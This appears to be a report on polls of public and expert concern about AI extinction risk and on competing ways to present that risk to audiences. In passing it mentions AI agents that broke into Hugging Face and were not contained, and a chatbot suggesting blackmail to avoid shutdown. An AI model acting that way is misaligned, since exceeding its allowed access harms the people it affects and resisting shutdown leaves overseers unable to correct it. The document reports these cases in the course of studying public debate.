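| At least somewhat concerned about each cause | US, April 2023 | 46% | 52% | 53% | 66% |

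A woman might think nuclear war is the most likely way for humanity to end, followed by climate change, a pandemic and then AI, and be somewhat concerned about all four. If a pollster asks for only the most likely cause, she names nuclear war. If she can name three, she adds climate change and a pandemic, but not AI. Her opinion stays the same, but she counts as concerned about AI in only one of the four polls, the one in which YouGov asks about each danger separately.

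The two American polls give the clearest evidence of this. They took place in the same month, yet the figure for AI is more than ten times as high in one as in the other, a gap that a real change in opinion cannot explain. AI ranks fifth of nine in YouGov's poll and last of five in the Rethink Priorities poll, so the change of format alters the percentage but not AI's low position relative to nuclear war.

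The two British polls also differ in how many answers people gave. Almost everyone in Elsey and Moss's survey gave three, whereas people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen about two on average. Dividing each percentage by the number of answers per person gives a rough share of all mentions. Climate change gets about 19 percent in both polls (58 divided by three and 38 divided by two), so its big lead in the open question came mostly from the extra answers. AI's share rises from about 3 percent when people had to think of it themselves to between 8 and 9 percent when it was on the list.

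Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons, both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, in which case seeing it on a pollster's list may reassure them that the answer is acceptable. An explainer needs to introduce the idea to the first group, but show the second that other people take it seriously.

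The ranking of open answers also depends on how they are sorted. Elsey and Moss had a language model sort them into categories and then checked its work by hand. They counted "nuclear war" under weapons of mass destruction but "world war" under war in general. With the two categories combined, 75 percent of people named some kind of war or weapon, well ahead of climate change. With the categories separate, climate change ranks first, so reporting only the top category would suggest that Britons see it as a deadlier threat than war.

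Small changes of wording seem to matter less than the format. Critics of an earlier YouGov poll thought its opening questions, about machines overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development, had primed people to worry. YouGov moved or removed those questions and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share at least somewhat concerned was 46 percent both times. YouGov also randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the supporters' argument and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

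Naming a specific cause appears to raise concern. Earlier in the same poll, only 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about extinction by AI than about extinction from any cause, which includes it. YouGov attributed the result to the *conjunction fallacy*, the tendency to find a detailed event more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. A video that describes a detailed scenario may have the same effect, though a poll question is only indirect evidence of that.

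YouGov's 46 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent come from different questions, so the 27-point gap doesn't measure a rise in fear. YouGov asked in 2023 about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked in 2026 whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival, a weaker claim that more people can accept. Concern has probably grown, but these two polls can't show by how much.

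### Awareness, concern and salience

Surveys measure at least three attitudes that headlines tend to merge. *Awareness* is whether a person names or recognises AI as a possible cause of human extinction. *Concern* is how worried a person is about it when a pollster asks about it. *Salience* is how high a person ranks AI among important problems.

The longest series of awareness surveys comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to draw public attention to existential risks. It asks people to list the most likely causes of human extinction in their own words, as Elsey and Moss later did in Britain. The share of Americans who mentioned AI rose from 7 percent in the first round to 12 percent and then 24 percent in later rounds.

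The last round had 300 online participants, and the researchers themselves had doubts about the result. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 24 percent (72 people) is about 5 points (1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300)), so chance alone is unlikely to explain a doubling from 12 percent. But this formula assumes that everyone had an equal chance of taking part. People who answer online surveys may spend more time than average with AI tools and AI news, and the mix of people can differ between rounds. Awareness has probably risen, but 24 percent is best treated as a rough estimate of its current level.

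Even people who believe in the risk rarely treat it as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. The 25 percent in the title are voters who thought extinction likely but didn't list AI.

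If 27 percent expect extinction and 25 percent expect it without listing AI among their top two issues, only about 2 percent both expect extinction and list AI. Roughly another 4 percent list AI without thinking extinction likely. Most of the voters who care most about AI therefore seem to be concerned about something else, perhaps jobs, schools or data centres. Rounding makes these small figures uncertain, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction drives political interest in AI.

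It is too strong to say that people "don't care" about AI. Somebody who can pick only two issues, and who worries about AI but worries more about rent and medical bills, has to leave AI out. A limit of three causes of extinction has the same effect. Some of the 27 percent may also have meant an extinction centuries away, or may have picked "likely" without much thought. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent. Estimates that vary so widely suggest that many people were guessing.

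Americans are not alone in giving AI low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed people in five countries and found that AI ranked low among the problems they considered important. Seismic has a stake in how people interpret this result, because two of its staff, with colleagues from other organisations, wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained public action. The low ranking is consistent with that argument, but also with the view that too few people have heard a convincing case for the risk.

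Two surveys from April 2023 show a similar gap between concern and everyday worry. Rethink Priorities found that about 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, while 46 percent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. People can be concerned about that possibility without worrying about it day to day.

The Chapman results list how common each fear is, though Brancaccio told Marketplace listeners that he thought of them as a priority list for anyone who wants to improve the world. Many people can share a mild fear, while a few hold a rarer one so strongly that it decides how they vote. Support for a policy is also separate from how much it influences votes, and the 86 percent who want independent safety standards may include many people who would never choose a candidate for that reason.

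### Who worries about which danger

Democrats and younger Americans are more concerned about climate change than Republicans and older Americans, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025. Views on AI follow these divisions less closely. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), based on 1,330 people surveyed in February and March, 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 17 percent expected a positive one. The negative share was 47 percent among Democrats and 52 percent among independents, although only 115 independents took part.

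In Britain in 2024, Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters were more likely than Conservative and Reform supporters to name climate change as a cause of extinction, while Reform supporters tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss offer a sensible explanation, which is that Reform voters seldom named climate change and so had an answer left for something less obvious. If they are right, the format is again part of the reason for the party difference.

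In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60 percent of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. The gap exists partly because young adults were far more likely to expect humanity to end soon, whatever the cause. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a study by social psychologists in which a third of the Americans surveyed felt that the world would end in their lifetimes. An alarming film about AI may therefore reach many viewers who already expect a catastrophe but haven't decided what will cause it.

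People who used AI were once more worried about it than people who didn't. In 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, by contrast, 46 percent of people who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. The surveys asked about different harms, so this may not be a true reversal. Frequent users in 2023 were also early adopters, and probably younger than average. By early 2026, only 16 percent of Annenberg's respondents had gone a month without using AI, and people who still avoid it may do so because they dislike it.

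Nearly all of these results come from the United States and Britain. In August 2024 The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The summary, *Existential threats*, emphasises differences between regions. Makers of English-language videos should be careful about assuming that viewers around the world think like Americans.

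### What people think AI is and how it could do harm

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the result does not mean that the majority dismiss autonomous AI. CBS News found the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

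Many people accept that AI will become very intelligent without concluding that it will kill everyone. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 67 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Only 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten. Kurzgesagt spends most of its AI video on how machines could surpass us. If those estimates still roughly hold, viewers are more likely to accept that part of the argument than the claim that a more intelligent machine would be deadly.

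Because polls offer ready-made answers, they cannot show how people reason in their own words. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) instead used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, then discussed those topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023). They revised their categories as they went, aiming to build a theory rather than test one. The interviews show how insiders make sense of AI. The articles and posts are closer to what the public encounters, but they can't show how a typical reader interprets them.

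Anthis and colleagues found three recurring debates:

- The debate about method concerns how people make AI. At one end, experts write its rules from the top down. At the other, abilities emerge from the bottom up as companies add computing power.
- The debate about mind concerns what AI is, from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike "digital mind" that might serve as a coworker or companion.
- The debate about morality concerns how people should use AI, and above all whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

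A person's position in one debate about AI can make a claim in another hard to believe. Someone who thinks programmers write every rule an AI follows will expect them to be able to fix a dangerous one. Kurzgesagt's explanation that nobody knows exactly what happens inside neural networks corrects that assumption, and explainers have to make this point before they discuss losing control. A chatbot that suggests blackmail to avoid a shutdown sounds like a malfunction to someone who thinks of AI as a tool, but may sound like a threat to someone who thinks of it as a mind.

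People easily attribute minds to machines. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist with a few simple rules, impressed its users. Anthis and colleagues review later experiments in which researchers introduced a chatbot through different metaphors, such as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, to see how each affected users' impressions of its warmth and competence. Explainers' metaphors of flatworms, squirrels and ants all place AI on a scale of living things. A viewer who accepts that picture may find it natural that AI would compete with us, without hearing a separate argument for it.

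The professionals also struggled to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, whose work Anthis and colleagues discuss, argue that an AI system includes both the software and the people around it. They warn that debates about AI risk can mistake human decisions for independent action by the machine. The July break-in fits both answers Quinnipiac offered, because AI agents carried out the attack, but people at OpenAI had built the agents and failed to contain them.

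## Four views on how AI risk should be presented to the public

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, but hardly any of them treat it as a priority. Campaigners, researchers and video makers have different explanations for this gap, so they give different advice on how to present the risk. Some want videos to state the extinction risk plainly. Some would begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs. Others think AI should not be grouped with pandemics and nuclear war at all, and a few video makers prefer to show viewers that experts disagree.

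People can combine these views. ControlAI wants plain talk about extinction, but it sponsored Hank Green, who says he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. The deepest disagreement is between people who accept the risk and argue about how to explain it, and people who doubt it deserves this much attention.

### Stating the extinction risk plainly

ControlAI, the Existential Risk Observatory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think people should hear the full claim that advanced AI could kill everyone. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give ControlAI's reasons in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They say nobody has ever explained the risk in plain terms to most of the lawmakers and journalists they reach. ControlAI has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had not heard of the 2023 statement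 on AI risk. If the public is equally uninformed, extinction by AI ranks low in polls because few people know the argument, not because they have considered and rejected it.

ControlAI also thinks people readily see why it is dangerous to build something very powerful that nobody understands or can predict, and that they are happy to leave the details to experts. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, divides a campaign into four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. He considers persuasion the easiest, since people already want to stay alive, and says that ControlAI more or less skips it.

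Supporters of plain speaking also believe softer messages mislead people. Miotti and his co-authors describe a US senator asking Sam Altman whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that softening a warning also makes listeners suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and ask for much stronger rules. He reasons that someone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than a yearly report, so politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect large companies from competition. The governor vetoed it. One of the drafters drew the opposite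 lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed, and Soares concedes that the episode fits both explanations.

ControlAI's strategy depends on people fearing extinction specifically. It wants an international ban on superintelligence, which would require governments to give up economic and military advantages. Miotti and colleagues think only the fear of extinction could outweigh that loss, and that people who vaguely dislike AI would settle for weak rules. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. It counts any staff time spent promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure.

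If ControlAI is right, the message should appeal to both left and right, because almost nobody wants to die, and it should become more effective with repetition. Miotti and colleagues estimate that the average person needs to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, a rule of thumb from marketing. They expect further gains after dozens of viewings, but acknowledge that no academic research supports this.

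A video maker who took this advice would mention extinction early, name the scientists who fear it and ask viewers to contact their representatives. They would present the July break-in at Hugging Face as an early sign that companies cannot control what they build. The Existential Risk Observatory cares more about who delivers the message, and recommends getting famous professors such as Hinton and Bengio into the largest media outlets. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, favours being direct, even with strangers in bars and airports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told the creators in Berkeley that people want to hear more when he says "I think we might all die".

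ControlAI's best evidence comes from British politicians. By early 2026 it had briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 had backed its campaign. A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, looked up five of those 35, and found just one who had spoken about superintelligence. ControlAI's goal is a ban. The text its supporters signed cites the risk of extinction but proposes only "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which an MP could support without wanting a ban. Miotti and colleagues estimate, mostly from gut feeling, that the chance of achieving the ban is about 10 percent with an annual budget of $50 million and 30 percent with $500 million.

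Soares points to the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. However, most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The reactions of people who agree to endorse a book are also a poor predictor of how YouTube viewers will react.

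Opinion polls give this view mixed support. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that awareness in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys has more than tripled since December 2022. Three quarters of respondents still don't name AI, so awareness could rise much further. But some voters in The Argument's June poll thought extinction by AI likely and still left AI out of their top issues, so persuading people to care enough to act may be harder than Alfour thinks.

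### Beginning with harms people recognise

Trippenbach and colleagues also believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they think extinction is a poor starting point for talking to the public about AI risk. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want regulation, and expect governments to stand up to the technology lobby only when voters rank AI among the important problems. They think three years of prominent extinction warnings have not led voters to do so, for three psychological reasons.

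The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and self-esteem. A viewer who hears that everyone will die may therefore dismiss the warning to relieve the anxiety. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the bold title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to catch people's attention but then have this effect on most of them.

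They also argue that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who expects it to gain the same amount every year as in the first would predict only an elevenfold increase. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, so a reader who expects linear progress will find the later months absurd. Researchers have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it.

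Their last reason is that people engage less with matters remote from their own lives. This reflects what psychologists call the *self-reference effect*, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and although films such as *The Matrix* help people picture one, they can also make a serious warning sound like fiction.

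Trippenbach and colleagues cite research for all three premises but test none of them on AI. The studies they cite on death, for instance, come from fields such as cancer care and advertising. The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring that this research applies to AI, without direct experimental evidence. They did test 18 short messages on Americans, and existential risk ranked last of six themes. That result is consistent with all three premises, but people would also rank the theme low if they found extinction implausible.

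Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data, which they describe as illustrative. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, but in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing when news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They see this as a sign that people respond to a loss they can imagine in their own family.

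Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample to the premises. It also threatens mass death and lies outside most people's experience, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of people remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it suggests that a remote danger can become vivid if viewers can connect it to something they already know. The premise about exponential growth is as much a reason to explain growth better as to change the subject.

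A video maker who accepted this view would begin with somebody the viewer might know. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a teenager uses ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and builders are putting up a data centre behind the local school. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that extinction is his main worry but that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". In a script about the July break-in, the video maker might ask who would pay if similar software broke into the viewer's bank.

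The strategy can reduce the risk of extinction only if public anger leads to broad rules. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a scandal about chatbots and children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder new to the field, gives a British precedent. After Molly Russell's death, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content Instagram had shown her. Public debate gradually moved from bad posts to the design of the platform, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original case. One success doesn't show how often this happens, and the founder cites American gun control as a case where enormous pressure produced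 no federal law.

The founder's other evidence is weaker. The founder notes that about 300 people came to the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, in London, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, so this comparison is weak evidence of which cause moves people more. The founder also cites a Seismic finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's research among other polls, describe the same concern as steady at around 60 percent.

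Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects a popular movement on AI risk. In *Transformer*, he warns that a campaign covering everybody's concerns may end up dropping extinction risk, and that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, often make poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape them.

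ControlAI and Seismic disagree partly because they want different policies. Pressure from parents and workers might well lead to mandatory safety tests, but it is much less likely to lead to a ban on superintelligence, because many of those parents would be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots.

### Rejecting the catastrophe frame

Other critics think explainers should not put AI in the same class of catastrophe as pandemics or nuclear war. Some see no scientific support for the claim, and some believe it serves the AI industry. They expect videos about extinction to make viewers overestimate what AI can do and think less about the people who sell and misuse it. They advise video makers to treat AI as a technology that companies build and people use, and to report harms that have already happened. They would see the July break-in as a company's failure to secure its own test.

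Their best evidence about experts comes from a University College London team that asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent) were all more common. Another 4.0 percent concerned whether people can align and control AI, a problem central to most extinction arguments, but the two categories together make up only about 7 percent. Karanam sorted the answers by hand and says this involved subjective judgement, though a few debatable cases would not close the gap.

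Researchers look much more worried in a survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

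The findings of the two surveys can both be right. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. She would be among the 97 percent who did not name existential risk in the London survey and in the worried half of the AI Impacts survey. Extinction is evidently not the main worry of most AI researchers, but about half of them think it is more likely than the chance of a crash most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

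Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the questions in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. AI Impacts invited him to take part in the 2023 round, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task. If other sceptics also declined, the results overstate how worried researchers are. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate the method because they misunderstand it.

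The response rate was low enough that the survey could substantially overstate or understate researchers' concern. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio notes that the survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because it invited researchers who had published at certain conferences and in one journal, where those companies now publish less. If company staff are more worried than academics, the survey understates concern.

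### What changed among experts in 2026

The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but opinion may have moved less than that. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in the 2023 round gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once just over half choose 10 or higher, even if few have changed their minds.

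Neither survey covers the events of 2026, when prominent researchers began to give high estimates in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was supporting a warning by Jacob Coxon. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger was giving a personal opinion and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

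Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said nobody knows how to estimate the chance. That supports the critics' complaint that these numbers are not measurements, but the same complaint applies to an expert who puts the chance near zero.

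Several estimates are higher still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An explainer that put these estimates in one chart would mislead viewers, because the figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

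Campaigners selected some of the people who made these statements. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, explains that Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that the group is not representative. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Ladish, Palisade's founder. Experts also issued joint warnings during the year, including an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others. These warnings show who is concerned, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

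Two broader groups of experts also expressed concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. However, the examples of catastrophe included a $100 billion loss, which one severe hurricane can cause. Neither result shows that these experts expect extinction.

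The claim that experts see nothing to worry about is hard to defend in late 2026. Critics have a stronger case when they say that nobody has demonstrated the danger scientifically, and that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. An accurate video could report that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but it could not present extinction as an established forecast, as a climate video can with further warming.

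### Whether extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics suspect that warnings about extinction can work as advertising for AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful. Coxon tried to prevent this suspicion in his resignation post by adding, "This is not a marketing stunt," International Business Times reported. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

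Warnings may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Soares quotes JD Vance, the US vice-president, arguing that regulation would entrench existing technology firms and shut out new ones.

A different complaint is that distant scenarios take attention away from present harms. According to Transformer, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has written that the dominant debate on AI safety mainly serves technology institutions and rich countries. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the possibility of extinction seems to dwarf every other problem, and that this influences what funders support. It notes that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that the idea attracts money, but research on controlling AI does not obviously help the companies that sell it. OpenAI's own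 grants for work on the safety of superhuman AI, which AlgorithmWatch also mentions, are better evidence that the debate serves technology institutions.

Much of the AI industry evidently does not think it benefits from the warnings, since its political allies attack the people who give them. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Those backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" who hold back American progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI and has started his own super PAC. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed the warnings as "propaganda". Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140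 million, Transformer reports.

The same super PACs accuse advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included the AI safety movement's biggest donors. That charge could be true of one company without being true of the whole industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he also saw a real risk that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose measures that would hurt them. A warning can be true even if somebody profits from it, but viewers still have good reason to want to know who paid for a video and who supplied its experts.

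### Showing viewers the disagreement

Video makers can also show viewers the dispute. Hank Green pointed The Philadelphia Inquirer to the range of interviews on his personal channel. His guests included critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context instead presented the dispute in a single film, which adapts that book and includes interviews with people who disagree about the book. When 80,000 Hours announced the film, it described the book's argument as only one of several reasons to worry about AI.

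The case for presenting AI risk as an unresolved question is that this reflects what is known. Experts with similar information put the risk anywhere from almost zero to more than 50%, so a video that presents one number as settled misinforms its audience. Viewers who hear the objections from a presenter they like may also feel less deceived when they meet those objections elsewhere. The approach assumes that viewers can accept uncertainty without concluding that there is nothing to worry about. A script about the July break-in would explain what the agents did, then let a worried expert and a sceptical one say what they think it means for future systems.

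The guests have to reflect the spread of opinion, however, and a debate between one optimist and one pessimist would leave out the many researchers who are both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one.

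Green also spreads the disagreement over several videos and two channels, so somebody who watched only SciShow's sponsored episode would not have heard the critics he interviewed elsewhere. A single film with several speakers avoids this problem, but it takes longer to make and is harder to follow.

Leicht told Transformer that he is wary of explaining existential risk to people who may lack the background to contribute productively to the debate, and that he has no solution. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for AI safety content creators, is more optimistic and says he can explain the danger to his own parents.

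### Questions on which the views part

Researchers can test several of the disagreements between these views because they concern how audiences react. ControlAI expects people who hear the extinction claim to accept it and, after enough repetition, to act on it, while Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to reject it. If exposure changes minds, it still matters which harm a video presents first. Concern about jobs or children could grow into concern about catastrophe, or it could take up the attention that campaigners need for extinction risk.

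The two groups also differ over fear. ControlAI believes that fear of extinction makes a costly ban politically possible. According to terror management theory, the same fear makes people defensive. Advocates of showing disagreement would probably frighten viewers less, but viewers who hear experts contradict each other might also see less reason to act.

Comparisons with other dangers could also have more than one effect. The signatories of the 2023 statement used pandemics and nuclear war to show how seriously governments should take AI. Bengio has contrasted AI with climate change, saying that humanity had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI, according to International Business Times. Critics who want AI treated as an ordinary technology would expect both comparisons to exaggerate the danger.

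Finally, the views differ on how paid content affects trust. ControlAI treats sponsorship as an efficient way to reach people who have never heard its argument. Others suspect a hidden interest behind talk of extinction. If they are right about audiences, viewers who notice the sponsor may trust the message less, and perhaps the presenter too.

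## Whether watching or reading changes what people believe and do

Researchers have questioned people just before and after a talk, an article or a short film about AI risk, and each time at least some answers moved towards greater worry. Most of these studies lack a comparison group, and none of the researchers checked later whether the change had lasted. Video makers rarely run such studies and mostly judge their work by how long people watch. Nobody seems to have tested whether most viewers of a popular video accept or reject the case for extinction risk once they hear it.

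### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 attendees' answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

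The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carry on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the midpoints. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median exaggerates the change because it can only move by a whole range, so it rises 20 points when a few people near the middle of the audience move up. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

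The attendees who knew least about the arguments raised their estimates most. Among the 15 who said they had previously heard or read a little about them, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 people with moderate knowledge and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more use of the objections, such as the idea that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. Two people are too few to support that explanation, and the experts may already have known the arguments.

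This pattern fits poorly with ControlAI's belief that a message gains force with repetition. If years of exposure steadily raised people's estimates, the well-read attendees should have arrived with higher ones than the newcomers, but all the groups started at about the same level. Self-selection could explain this, since a newcomer who attends an evening talk with that title is probably more worried than most newcomers. The audience as a whole was certainly unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the 2023 statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk the figure was 96 percent, but it had started too high to rise much.

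Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, but little else could have changed people's answers within an hour, so the event is very likely the cause. It is harder to know whether people's beliefs changed too. Someone who answers the same question again after listening to Soares can easily guess which answer he hopes for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. They also found that people became more confident in their estimates, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed, though a wish to agree with the speaker could also raise confidence.

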